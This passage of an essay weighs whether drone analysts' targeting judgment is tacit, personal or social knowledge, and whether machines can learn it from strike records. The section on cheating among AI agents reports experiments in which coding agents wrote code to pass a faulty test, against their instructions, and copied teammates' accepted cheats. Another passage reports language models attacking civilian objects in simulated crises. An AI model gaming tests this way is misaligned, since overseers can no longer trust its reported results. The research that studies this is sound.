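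Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) for the Air Force. They named the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Mastery meant the moments when an expert stops monitoring herself and becomes absorbed in the work. By 1991 the brothers had dropped mastery and added advanced beginner after novice. They illustrate the later version with drivers and chess players, but it would fit the analyst's career too.

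As a novice, she gets rules she can apply without knowing anything about the valley. She might be told to report any adult carrying something longer than a metre, much as a learner driver is told to change gear at ten miles an hour. Both rules soon fail, because a loaded car that changes gear at that speed on a hill stalls, and the valley is full of farmers whose hoes are long enough to be reported.

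After some months she is an advanced beginner. She has seen enough examples to recognise things nobody could define for her, such as a hurried walk, much as drivers learn the sound of a straining engine. Her instructor can now give her looser advice, which the brothers call maxims. He might tell her to stay on anyone who seems to be keeping watch, advice that would have meant nothing to her in her first week.

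By the time she is competent, she notices far more than she can weigh, so she chooses a way of looking at the scene. If she decides to treat the compound as a possible rocket store, she can concentrate on what comes out of the gate and ignore the goats. Nobody can give her a rule for this choice. She feels relief when it turns out well and dismay when it does not, and the brothers think these feelings move her to the next stage.

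Once she is proficient, she no longer chooses how to look at the compound. She sees it as a farm at the end of the day, but she still has to work out whether to ask for another camera or ask the crew to wait. As an expert, she has met so many scenes that she responds to each kind without working out what to do, and she says "wait" before thinking about why.

The brothers tested the last stage on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. They had him add numbers, which he heard at about one a second, while he played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games. With his mind occupied by sums, he can hardly have been calculating many moves ahead. But he was only one player, playing ordinary positions. The brothers say that a chess master has to go back to analysis when faced with an artificial problem that resembles no real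 game. On their own account, then, the analyst's expertise would carry over only to places where the scenes resemble those she knows. In a very unfamiliar place, she would work from rules again until she had gained new experience.

Much of the model rests on introspection. Hubert told Shields and colleagues that he and Stuart thought about cars and drivers, then changed them to planes and pilots when they handed the work over. The 1980 report does use flight manuals and interviews with pilots, and it cites some experiments. In one, 22 of 24 people solved a logic puzzle when it was about stamps on sealed letters, but only seven solved the same puzzle with arbitrary symbols. This shows that familiar content helps people reason, but it doesn't show that experts do without rules. Another cited study found that judges followed published guidelines on bail and sentencing in a laboratory, but in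 court relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers. The brothers thought experience had taught the judges to trust experts over rules. Experience had also taught them to rely on other people, which fits Collins's account better than Dreyfus's.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's advice on training is more useful than their evidence. They warn against aids that improve a student's performance at one stage but keep her from reaching the next. Software that put a box around every long object would help a novice analyst on her first day, but if she kept using it, she might never learn to recognise a scene as a farm at the end of the day.

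### How instructor pilots scanned their instruments

Hubert Dreyfus found the example of instructor pilots most interesting. They taught beginners to scan the instruments in a fixed order and believed they did the same. As he told the story in 1995, Air Force psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes and found that they used different orders in different situations. The instructors had stopped following the rule as they became experts, without noticing the change.

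He was probably thinking of *Visual Scanning*, a mid-1970s report by De Maio, Parkinson and Thorpe, though its details differ from his account. The researchers showed 12 students and 12 instructors slides of a training jet's instruments and had them press a lever when they spotted a wrong reading. They inferred scanning order from response times and did not track eye movements. They reasoned that a pilot who checks the instruments in a fixed order will be slowest on the ones he reaches last, whether the errors are small or large, so they looked for pilots whose response times ranked the instruments in the same order in both cases. Four students and no instructors met a strict version of this test. The instructors were nevertheless more accurate and slightly faster, averaging about 1.8 seconds against the students' 2.0.

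This fits the model only loosely. Eight of the students showed no fixed order either. The Air Force also told instructors to present scanning patterns only as examples and encouraged students to find what worked for them, so the instructors were not exactly breaking the rule they taught. De Maio and colleagues add that the instructors may have rechecked instruments out of habit, as they would in the air, which would have hidden any fixed order.

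Their second experiment bears more directly on whether skill is portable. Nine instructors, nine student pilots and nine university students searched grids of numbers in sequence, a task new to all of them. The instructors were no faster at first, but over eight rounds they cut their time by about nine seconds a round. The university students did not reliably improve, and the student pilots' gain came largely from one person. If experienced analysts learn in the same way, a transferred analyst may know little about her new valley on the first day but still learn what to look for sooner than a novice would.

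### Ethical expertise

Telling farmers from fighters takes trained perception, but whether to fire beside the compound is also a moral question. The brothers extended their model to ethics in a 1990 essay, *What Is Moral Maturity?*, and in a paper the following year, *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*. They were responding to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who put reasoning from universal principles at the top of moral development, and to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who built on Kohlberg's work. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991) answer that it is beginners who reason from principles. In their example, a child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is hiding. After the friend's death, the child adopts a maxim that permits lying when the truth could get someone seriously hurt, but that maxim will sometimes lead to regret too. With enough experience, the adult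 tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting either maxim.

The argument is that if ethical conduct is a skill like others, it should develop as they do. But ethics has no outcome as clear as winning or losing at chess. The brothers reply that success means doing what those already accepted as ethical experts do and approve of, and that learners must feel the regret or satisfaction that their society considers appropriate. They admit that this is circular, but deny that the circle is vicious. Hubert added in the interview that only experts can recognise experts. He described a study in which people watched videos of paramedics giving resuscitation. Competent viewers mistook competent paramedics for experts because those paramedics followed the rules, and only expert viewers chose correctly. With resuscitation, however, outsiders can at least count how many patients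 survive.

The Dreyfus brothers say that ethical experts do sometimes deliberate. A wise expert who feels certain retraces how she came to see the situation as she does, deliberately looks at details she had set aside, and then talks to people who disagree with her. The brothers had interviewed an Israeli pilot who shot down a very good opponent and took the next one for another ace because everything he did was surprising. The pilot was in serious trouble before he realised that the man was a beginner doing everything wrong. A drone crew that has just destroyed a real rocket team might likewise take the next truck for another rocket team. Even after a long discussion, two experts may disagree because they have different histories. The brothers ask only that each be able to understand the other's decision.

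Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, object that Dreyfus assumes experts have shed their prejudices in training, and that his account gives no hint that experts could endanger society. Interviewers had earlier raised a similar point with Dreyfus, asking about disabled people who believe that medical training teaches doctors to undervalue their lives. A doctor trained this way might feel satisfied after a bad decision, and colleagues with the same training would approve. Dreyfus blamed a style of medicine that weighs lives against equipment and money, and he praised nurses who stay close to their patients. His answer may help doctors, but it gives patients no way to tell whether a doctor's intuitions deserve their trust. Someone who reviews a strike has the same problem if the only people qualified to judge the crew are other crews.

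### Shoot/don't-shoot experiments

Restraint is defined more narrowly in the laboratory, and there is more direct evidence there that it is an individual skill. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) studied people playing a shooting game. According to ThirdAge's *Safer Shooting and Brain Training*, 88 young adults used a Nintendo Wii to shoot armed figures as quickly and accurately as they could. The players who shot the most civilians were worse at stopping a response they had already begun, but they were not especially impulsive in their movements.

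The researchers then gave some of the players three one-hour sessions of practice at holding back a response. In one exercise, players had to respond to some signals and ignore others. In another, a signal to stop came just after the signal to respond. A comparison group practised visual search for the same amount of time. Duke Today (2015) reported that the group trained to hold back then shot fewer civilians and more of the right targets, while the comparison group did not improve. The players had no teammates or commanders, so the improvement must have come from the players themselves.

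Later studies used more realistic settings. In *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't shoot decisions*, Biggs and Pettijohn objected that many earlier simulations were too unlike real encounters for researchers to learn much from them about soldiers or police. They used more realistic simulations to study how the ability to stop affects decisions to shoot. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues tested the training in live-ammunition exercises and also found an improvement.

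Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, reported a stricter trial. They registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 73 students to six online sessions of inhibition training or a closely matched task. Among the 49 who completed the training and the tests, inhibition training brought some benefit on a standard test of ignoring distractions, but none on a computerised shoot/don't-shoot task. The trained students had practised ignoring a distracting picture, whereas Biggs's players had practised stopping themselves, so the trial does not refute the earlier results. It does suggest that the benefit depends on training almost exactly the ability the task requires.

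The benefit of practice may also disappear under pressure. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) described an experiment in which undergraduates who practised a shooting simulation became less racially biased in whom they shot. The improvement vanished when they had to think about something else at the same time. Drone crews talk on several channels while they watch a screen, so they may lose the benefit too, though nobody has shown that trained crews react as the undergraduates did.

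These experiments support the personal view for one component of restraint, the ability to stop a shot one has started to take. In every experiment, the researchers had already decided who counted as a civilian, and most players could identify civilians at a glance. When the analyst asked the crew to wait, she had to work out what the men were carrying, not stop an action of her own. That required knowledge of irrigation, which she could not have gained by practising stopping.

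### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuition is often right. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they agreed that expert intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions fairly well, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, however experienced they are. Confidence is not a reliable guide, because people can feel just as certain when their intuitions are worthless.

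War can meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein class it with poker as an activity that is uncertain but has reliable cues, so good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing the result. The way people in the valley carry pipe may well be a reliable cue. The second condition is harder to meet, because if the crew fires and the men were farmers, somebody has to find that out and tell the analyst.

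The camera can show her that the missile hit the truck and killed four men, but not who they were. Ekelhof warns that confirming harm to civilians can require people on the ground. On 29 August 2021, after hours of surveillance, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had apparently mistaken water containers for explosives. Senior officers defended the strike until *New York Times* reporters traced the driver, who worked for an aid organisation, and the military admitted the mistake on 17 September. The crew got this feedback in less than three weeks because reporters could reach the house and talk to the family, but it might never come after a strike in a remote valley.

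The feedback an analyst does get may also be lopsided. If she asks the crew to wait and the men turn out to be a rocket team, she will hear about the rockets they fire. If she says nothing and the crew kills four farmers, she may hear only that the strike succeeded. Learning from both experiences would make her steadily more willing to let crews fire. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease himself. Something similar happens when staff record the dead as fighters because the crew had judged their truck to be hostile.

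The Dreyfuses reply that people learn ethics from regret and other feelings about what they have done, which they can have even if no one measures the results. An analyst could regret a strike that her commander counted as a success. Hubert also cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, which found that those who let themselves become involved with patients and faced their failures became experts, while those who found this too painful remained merely competent and often burned out. On this view, an armed force should make sure its crews find out what they have done, because shielding them from it stops them from becoming experts.

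It is a good argument for telling crews more, but the analyst cannot regret the deaths of farmers if she believes they were fighters. She may well feel the satisfaction that the Dreyfuses count as a sign of success. Hubert's interviewers made nearly the same point about a doctor who turns off life support, since nobody can ask the patient afterwards. He answered that one can ask the family five years later, but those who strike from a distance can rarely do that. Simulated cases of the kind Thorpe wanted for pilots would help, because instructors could replay old strikes and tell trainees the outcome, but only where somebody had discovered what the outcome was.

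So the personal view holds better for some of the analyst's abilities than for others. She can check her ability to recognise a launcher against later photographs, and her sense of families' evening routines against what the same families do the next day. These judgments meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Her sense of when it is right to fire has been corrected far less by the people it affects, and more experience of the same kind would not make it much more trustworthy.

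### The body or the society

Hubert Dreyfus and Collins agree that skilled people do not work from rules, and both once said computers would not be able to drive in traffic. Dreyfus thought the main obstacle was that computers lack bodies. He told Shields and colleagues that people with bodies have arranged the world for people with bodies, so that even their reasoning draws on the experience of reaching for things and moving towards them. He admitted he had never managed to show this in detail. Driverless cars count against him at least as much as against Collins. A car has a front and a back and has to find a clear path, but it learned to drive without anything like a human body.

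Collins thinks that Dreyfus has mistaken a fact about people for a fact about knowledge. Skilled typists slow down when they think about the rules they first learned by, and Dreyfus would count this in favour of his model. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* records Collins's answer that this bears on "nothing but the way humans work". A machine could type as fast by following rules. Collins thinks the knowledge that machines cannot copy is what people get from society.

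Collins and Dreyfus argued about this using the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, yet she had learned a great deal from books read to her and talked fluently about the world. Collins took her case as evidence that someone can join a society's life through conversation, with very little help from the body. Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, with feelings, an inside and an outside, and that other people could move it around in the world.

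Their disagreement matters to an analyst who watches a valley from another continent. If Collins is right, she could make up for never having been there by talking at length with people who know it, and she should keep talking to them. If Dreyfus is right, she also needs to spend time there. Dreyfus's ethical expert still depends on society, because other people's approval decides what counts as expertise. But Dreyfus, unlike Collins, thinks the expert can keep what she has learned after leaving the people who trained her.

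## The case that records of practice are enough for a machine to learn from

If skilled people do not work from rules, an armed force might collect its analysts' decisions instead of asking them for rules. The analyst's knowledge of pipe and evenings affects what she does, because she asks crews to wait on some evenings and says nothing on others. A learning system given video of every scene she watched, and a note of what she asked for each time, could look for what distinguishes the evenings when she asked crews to wait. It can do this without putting the difference into words. On the records view, then, she would not have to explain anything and the system would not have to join her crew.

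Turner's account of habit could also support this view. If newcomers learn a crew's ways only from their colleagues' actions and reactions, a machine shown the same conduct has much of the same evidence. But records alone would not let the machine try things and be corrected.

### Guidance drawn from what tutors did

The most direct evidence comes from primary-school arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 700 real tutoring conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake. The collection pairs each mistake with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers who built it had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step method: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

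Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking, which it set out as eight steps. In their first study, GPT-4o then responded to 122 new mistakes, using one set of guidance at a time, and also scored the replies out of ten for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Its replies averaged about 0.25 points higher with the eight steps than with the experts' own method, and about 0.68 points higher than the replies the experts had written.

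The final sample in the second study was 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each read one kind of guidance, or none, and responded to five mistakes. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on the same mistakes. Reading the experts' method narrowed the gap to 0.43, and reading the eight steps closed it.

This advantage was mostly in tone. Novices with the eight steps wrote more caring replies than those with the experts' method, but the two groups did not differ reliably in usefulness. The eight steps tell tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement, whereas the experts' method lists encouragement as one of many options. About 60 percent of the replies from novices with the eight steps opened with something like "Great job". Language models scored the replies, and nobody measured whether pupils learned anything.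 Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample ranked the replies in a similar order, though they agreed with the model scores more closely on caring than on usefulness.

The eight steps are also in quite ordinary language. Any of the four experts could have said "start by praising the effort", but they had apparently not thought it worth a separate step. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. Cho and colleagues take their result to confirm Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. The result seems to me closer to the weaker claim that experts leave things out when they explain themselves.

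Some of the paper's further checks give the records view more support. Guidance drawn from one to three conversations gave unstable results, while guidance drawn from more conversations reliably beat the experts' replies, up to a point where adding more brought no further improvement. An older, weaker model gained nothing from the conversations. General teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the eight steps but produced clearly less useful replies, so the eight steps probably contain something about teaching arithmetic that general advice lacks.

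Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a comparable effect in a workplace. Their *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant's developers had trained it on past chats and had it favour the habits of the most productive agents. Agents with access solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Newer and weaker agents gained most, while the best gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement during outages, so they had learned from it.

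The best agents' practice thus reached people who had never sat beside them, as the records view predicts. But the company could tell who its best agents were, because chats are short and the customer's problem is either solved or not. An armed force that wanted to train a model on its best crews would first have to identify them.

### Tacit knowledge inside a language model

A model can match experts' choices because it has learned what they base those choices on, or because it has learned something that usually accompanies it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, mentions an image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses but was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in its training set. A model trained on strike records might similarly learn to predict a strike from the drone's descent, if crews usually descend once they have decided to fire. Its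 predictions would look expert until a crew descended for another reason, such as to get under the clouds, and the model wrongly predicted a strike.

Budding uses "tacit knowledge" in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990 and that helps to separate the two cases. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if someone could read the rule off its code or database. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs happen to match. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, where nobody has written the rule into the system but one internal mechanism produces all the outputs that the rule covers. For example, if a network answers "Paris" to a hundred differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, an engineer who alters the mechanism behind one answer will change all the others if they share that mechanism, but none of them if the network has memorised each question separately.

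Davies thought that neural networks would fail this test, because a word such as "coffee" sets off a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding replies that language models represent similar meanings by patterns similar enough for the same machinery to process them. Her main evidence, which she calls preliminary, is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

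Engineers could test a targeting model by altering whatever in it registers a child near a truck and checking whether its advice changed in every scene with a child. If it did, that would show that the model uses the cue, but not that it has collective tacit knowledge, which Collins defines by how people keep up with a changing group. Davies's definition concerns only the mechanism inside one system at one time.

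### Talk that nobody writes down

Collins now grants machines more than he did in 2010. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Thorne accept that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human society, and they treat the success of language models as partly a triumph for the sociology of knowledge. They object that the models learn from writing, while experts deal with new questions mostly by talking.

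Collins and Thorne's main example is a 2014 study in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists ignored it, even though its author was a physics professor and one of them called it professionally done, with clear figures. Their reasons included its style, its unfamiliar author and journal, and its resemblance to anti-relativity papers that the field had long since stopped discussing. They also knew that they might be missing another Einstein. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn what to ignore by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models don't take part in these conversations.

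But several of these reasons leave written traces. A model can look up a journal, an author's publications and who cites whom, and Collins and Thorne concede that it might arrive at similar criteria from text. They report no test in which a model judged the paper. They argue more convincingly that hardly anyone writes about a question while it is new. If a drone crew decided last week that a local militia's trucks were no longer hostile, the crew would have talked about it well before anyone revised a document.

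Collins and Thorne tested models on the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to show a goat and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three. In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version in which the boxes had glass doors, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still advised switching. A year or so later it answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed Fraser's version online in the meantime, or that developers had put the answer in by hand.

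In April 2025 they tried a new version, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models tested advised switching to improve the chance of winning the car. They also explained the original puzzle to some people and asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The remaining ten respondents all considered that a goat might be worth more than a car after an apocalypse. Someone who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a two in three chance of holding one. One respondent suggested a better option, which is to ask for the goat already on show.

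Collins and Thorne expect models to handle this puzzle within a year or two, because people will by then have written about it. But success would not show why the models had improved, since the cause could be either the published discussion or better reasoning. To find out, researchers would need to give unpublished puzzles to both older and newer models. Collins has in effect run one such trial. He kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly, although presumably nobody had written about that version. Collins and Thorne say that how it managed this "remains a puzzle", but the result counts against their explanation.

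They also describe a fault they call overshadowing, in which a model gives the standard answer to a case that differs in the one detail that matters. Nikhil Anand gave GPT-4o a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat was already dead when it was put in the box, and the model still put the chance of finding it alive at 50 percent. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the fault is a clear risk in targeting, where a model that had learned from thousands of rocket trucks might mistake a truck carrying irrigation pipe for one carrying rockets.

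### What mathematics shows

Collins and Thorne say that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that people have not discussed in writing. They allow that better design and training also improve models, but they insist the intelligence is in the humans. A mathematical result from July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this view. Mathematicians working with the AI model Fable found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three dimensions. People had written a great deal about the conjecture, but nobody had written down the counterexample because nobody knew it.

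Collins and Thorne leave room for such successes. In what they call hypernormal science, researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress is a matter of solving set puzzles, and they see no reason why machines should not help. Their example is molecular biology. Mathematical proof seems to qualify too, since mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid and software can check one. But they add that any field where computers contribute new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. If a machine's success is enough to show that a field is hypernormal, no success could count as evidence against their view. They would do better to say in advance which fields qualify, perhaps by asking whether people outside a field's community could check its answers.

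*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of mathematical systems in which a trained network proposes steps, an exact checker accepts or rejects the result, and training feeds the verdict back into the network. What the network has learned about which steps are worth trying stays in its weights, where nobody can state it. So the checker has moved the tacit part of the work into the machine without removing it. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the memory system the paper recommends, but this point does not depend on that product. The paper also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than solutions normally do, partly because the people who prompted the model cannot answer questions about the result.

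This is good evidence that a machine can acquire something like trained judgment without joining the experts, provided it can make very many attempts and have each one scored exactly. Targeting decisions can't be scored this way, because no calculation will show that four dead men were farmers or that the harm to civilians was excessive.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

A crew's standard for when to wait, unlike a proof checker's verdict, depends largely on what colleagues will tolerate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up what a group tolerates. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions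 forbade.

Only 7 percent of agents running one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents were not just repeating what they had seen. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

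The agents behaved much like people, who break rules more readily when they see others do it with approval. Vaid also gives a second explanation, that the record showed the agents a method that worked. Many of them copied cheats labelled as rejected in the record. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Both explanations are probably partly right.

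A teammate's warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheat in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

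What the agents had picked up carried over only weakly to their successors. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39 percent. Collins could fairly point out that the notes left out most of what the agents had learned by taking part.

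These experiments weaken his claim that only humans can absorb social rules, although the agents absorbed just one rule, in one kind of task, mostly from a record that marked what counted as acceptable. Models also varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so developers may have some control over whether a model follows its instructions or its colleagues. In a drone crew, a model that ignored its colleagues would miss their good habits, while one that treated past approvals as permission might conclude from a strike log that the written limits no longer applied.

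### Triage and targeting law

The military research closest to the records view is about medicine. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment to develop algorithms that people would trust to make decisions on which experts disagree, such as whom to treat first after an attack. With no agreed answer to check against, researchers compare the algorithm's choices with those of decision-makers whom others trust.

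*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how this can work in triage. Its scenarios offer choices that reflect a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion, and the researchers chose the attributes from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a triage case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him both need treatment, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unaligned model selects the thief for treatment first. A model instructed to give great weight to moral desert, meaning what people deserve, selects the other person, and its output refers to that person's greater "moral merit". *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA supported under In the Moment, extends the idea to choosing insurance.

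The method can give a model someone's priorities, but it cannot show that they are the right ones to copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide which wounded soldiers are treated first. A medic who went by moral desert would break that rule, and so would a model that copied him perfectly. The attributes also come partly from what experts said about their own decisions. If the experts relied on something they never mentioned, the model has no attribute for it, even though learning from records is meant to capture what experts leave unsaid.

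Tests on targeting law have been less reassuring. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects, and they tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. Newer models may do better. These were off-the-shelf models, not trained on a unit's decisions, so their failures are better evidence about learning from general text than about learning from records of practice.

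### Somalia after Maven arrived

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines what happened in Somalia after the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. The software had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so conditions there should have been relatively similar to those in its training data.

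Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Reports of civilian casualties followed about one strike in seven before Maven and more than one in five afterwards. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes alone would explain most of the extra deaths, but not about 19 of them.

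The rules for strikes had changed too. In 2016 the military still had to confirm a target's identity and make sure that bystanders would be safe, according to The War Horse. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and his administration relaxed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting principles.

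Looser rules could explain both the extra strikes and the higher rate of harm, because crews could fire more often and with less certainty. Maven may still have contributed, since software that finds more targets would also lead to more strikes, particularly if the rules let crews act on more of what it found. The comparison cannot separate these causes, because the two years "before Maven" include about eight months under the new rules. Monthly counts might help, since a rise that began in spring 2017 would point towards the rules, while Maven could account for more of a rise that began in 2018. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi seems right that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm, and nobody has shown that it increased harm either.

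Somalia is a weak test of the records view because Maven's early software learned to detect people and vehicles, not how analysts decide whether to attack them. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, it detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were his friends and that the three were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues more generally that developers have optimised such systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets rather than to reduce civilian harm.

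### What records of strikes leave out

To learn when to hold fire, a machine needs examples of crews holding fire. Armed forces document strikes because someone has to approve and assess them, but when the analyst asks the crew to wait and the truck drives away, there may be nothing to file. Even if the video survives, nobody may ever find out whether the bundles were pipe, so a model could not be trained on whether she was right to ask. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

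Her objection may leave no trace either, because a log could show that the crew followed the truck without showing that she had spoken up, how sure she sounded, or why the pilot listened. An armed force could record what crews say over their headsets and train a model on that. Collins and Thorne agree that a model in the company of experts might learn from their talk, though they think it would also need something like the structured upbringing and apprenticeship that people get. But an analyst who knows that investigators may one day go through every recorded word might keep a vague doubt to herself, even though such doubts are some of the most useful things she has to offer.

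Harm to civilians is missing from the records on a much larger scale. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. After one strike in August 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed four terrorists and no civilians, and internally it judged the claims of civilian casualties "non-credible". The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty International investigated the same strike and interviewed seven people, including witnesses. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes another case, in which a task force mistook a woman and a child for a man and never knew how many people it had killed.

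Even the public record is becoming less complete. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although it may still keep them internally. Corrections can also come too late to keep a model from learning the error. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports an official admission in August 2026 about attacks on Yemen in 2025. Records of places can be wrong too. US maps were wrong about a school in Minab, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list.

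Such gaps can mislead a model trained on the records. Suppose crews fire on 60 trucks, and staff record that 57 carried fighters and three carried civilians. If 12 of the 57 also carried civilians rather than fighters, the crews were wrong about 15 trucks, or one in four. The model would learn an error rate of one in twenty, and more files of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that rate.

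## Which parts of a targeting decision depend on the group

Gaps in strike records matter more for some parts of a targeting decision than for others. A machine can check whether a building is on a protected list without knowing who died in earlier strikes, but it cannot learn from incomplete records when a crew should have waited. The group, personal and records views may each be right about different parts of the decision, and three tests help separate those parts.

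### Three tests

A part of the judgment passes the statement test if someone could put it into words that an outsider would apply correctly. The outsider here is a capable officer with ordinary staff training who has never worked with the unit. If she can apply that part from a written page, an armed force can separate it from the unit as rules. If she cannot, the knowledge is tacit, but the test does not show which kind, because secrets, trained perception and shared standards all fail it. The laser builders' instruction to keep the leads "short" also failed it.

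The context test checks whether the right answer changes with social context. It adapts Collins and Kusch's distinction between a salute and a greeting. Applying it means keeping the physical scene the same and changing what the people involved would take it to mean. A wedding changes what gunfire means, whereas fog makes a truck harder to identify but doesn't change what it is.

The correction test is whether this part of the judgment would decay if the group's members stopped correcting one another. Collins and Turner could both accept this test, since a crew's habits may diverge without correction whether or not they rest on a collective standard. Two kinds of decay do not count. An analyst who stops practising gets rusty even if her old colleagues are as strict as ever, and a list goes out of date when buildings change, even if its users agree on how to read it.

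Part of a targeting judgment can be written down for use outside the unit if an outsider can apply it from the page and neither context nor correction makes much difference. If nobody can state it, but it stays the same across contexts and survives without correction, it belongs to the trained person. It depends on the group if nobody can fully state it, the right answer varies with social context, and people's answers would drift without correction. Often a part doesn't fit any one of these descriptions, which usually means it needs to be divided further.

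Nobody has run these tests on targeting staff. The answers in the table come from doctrine, experiments on related skills, and argument, and some may be wrong.

| Part of the decision | Can an outsider apply it from a written statement? | Does the right answer change with social context? | Would it decay without correction? | Main kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
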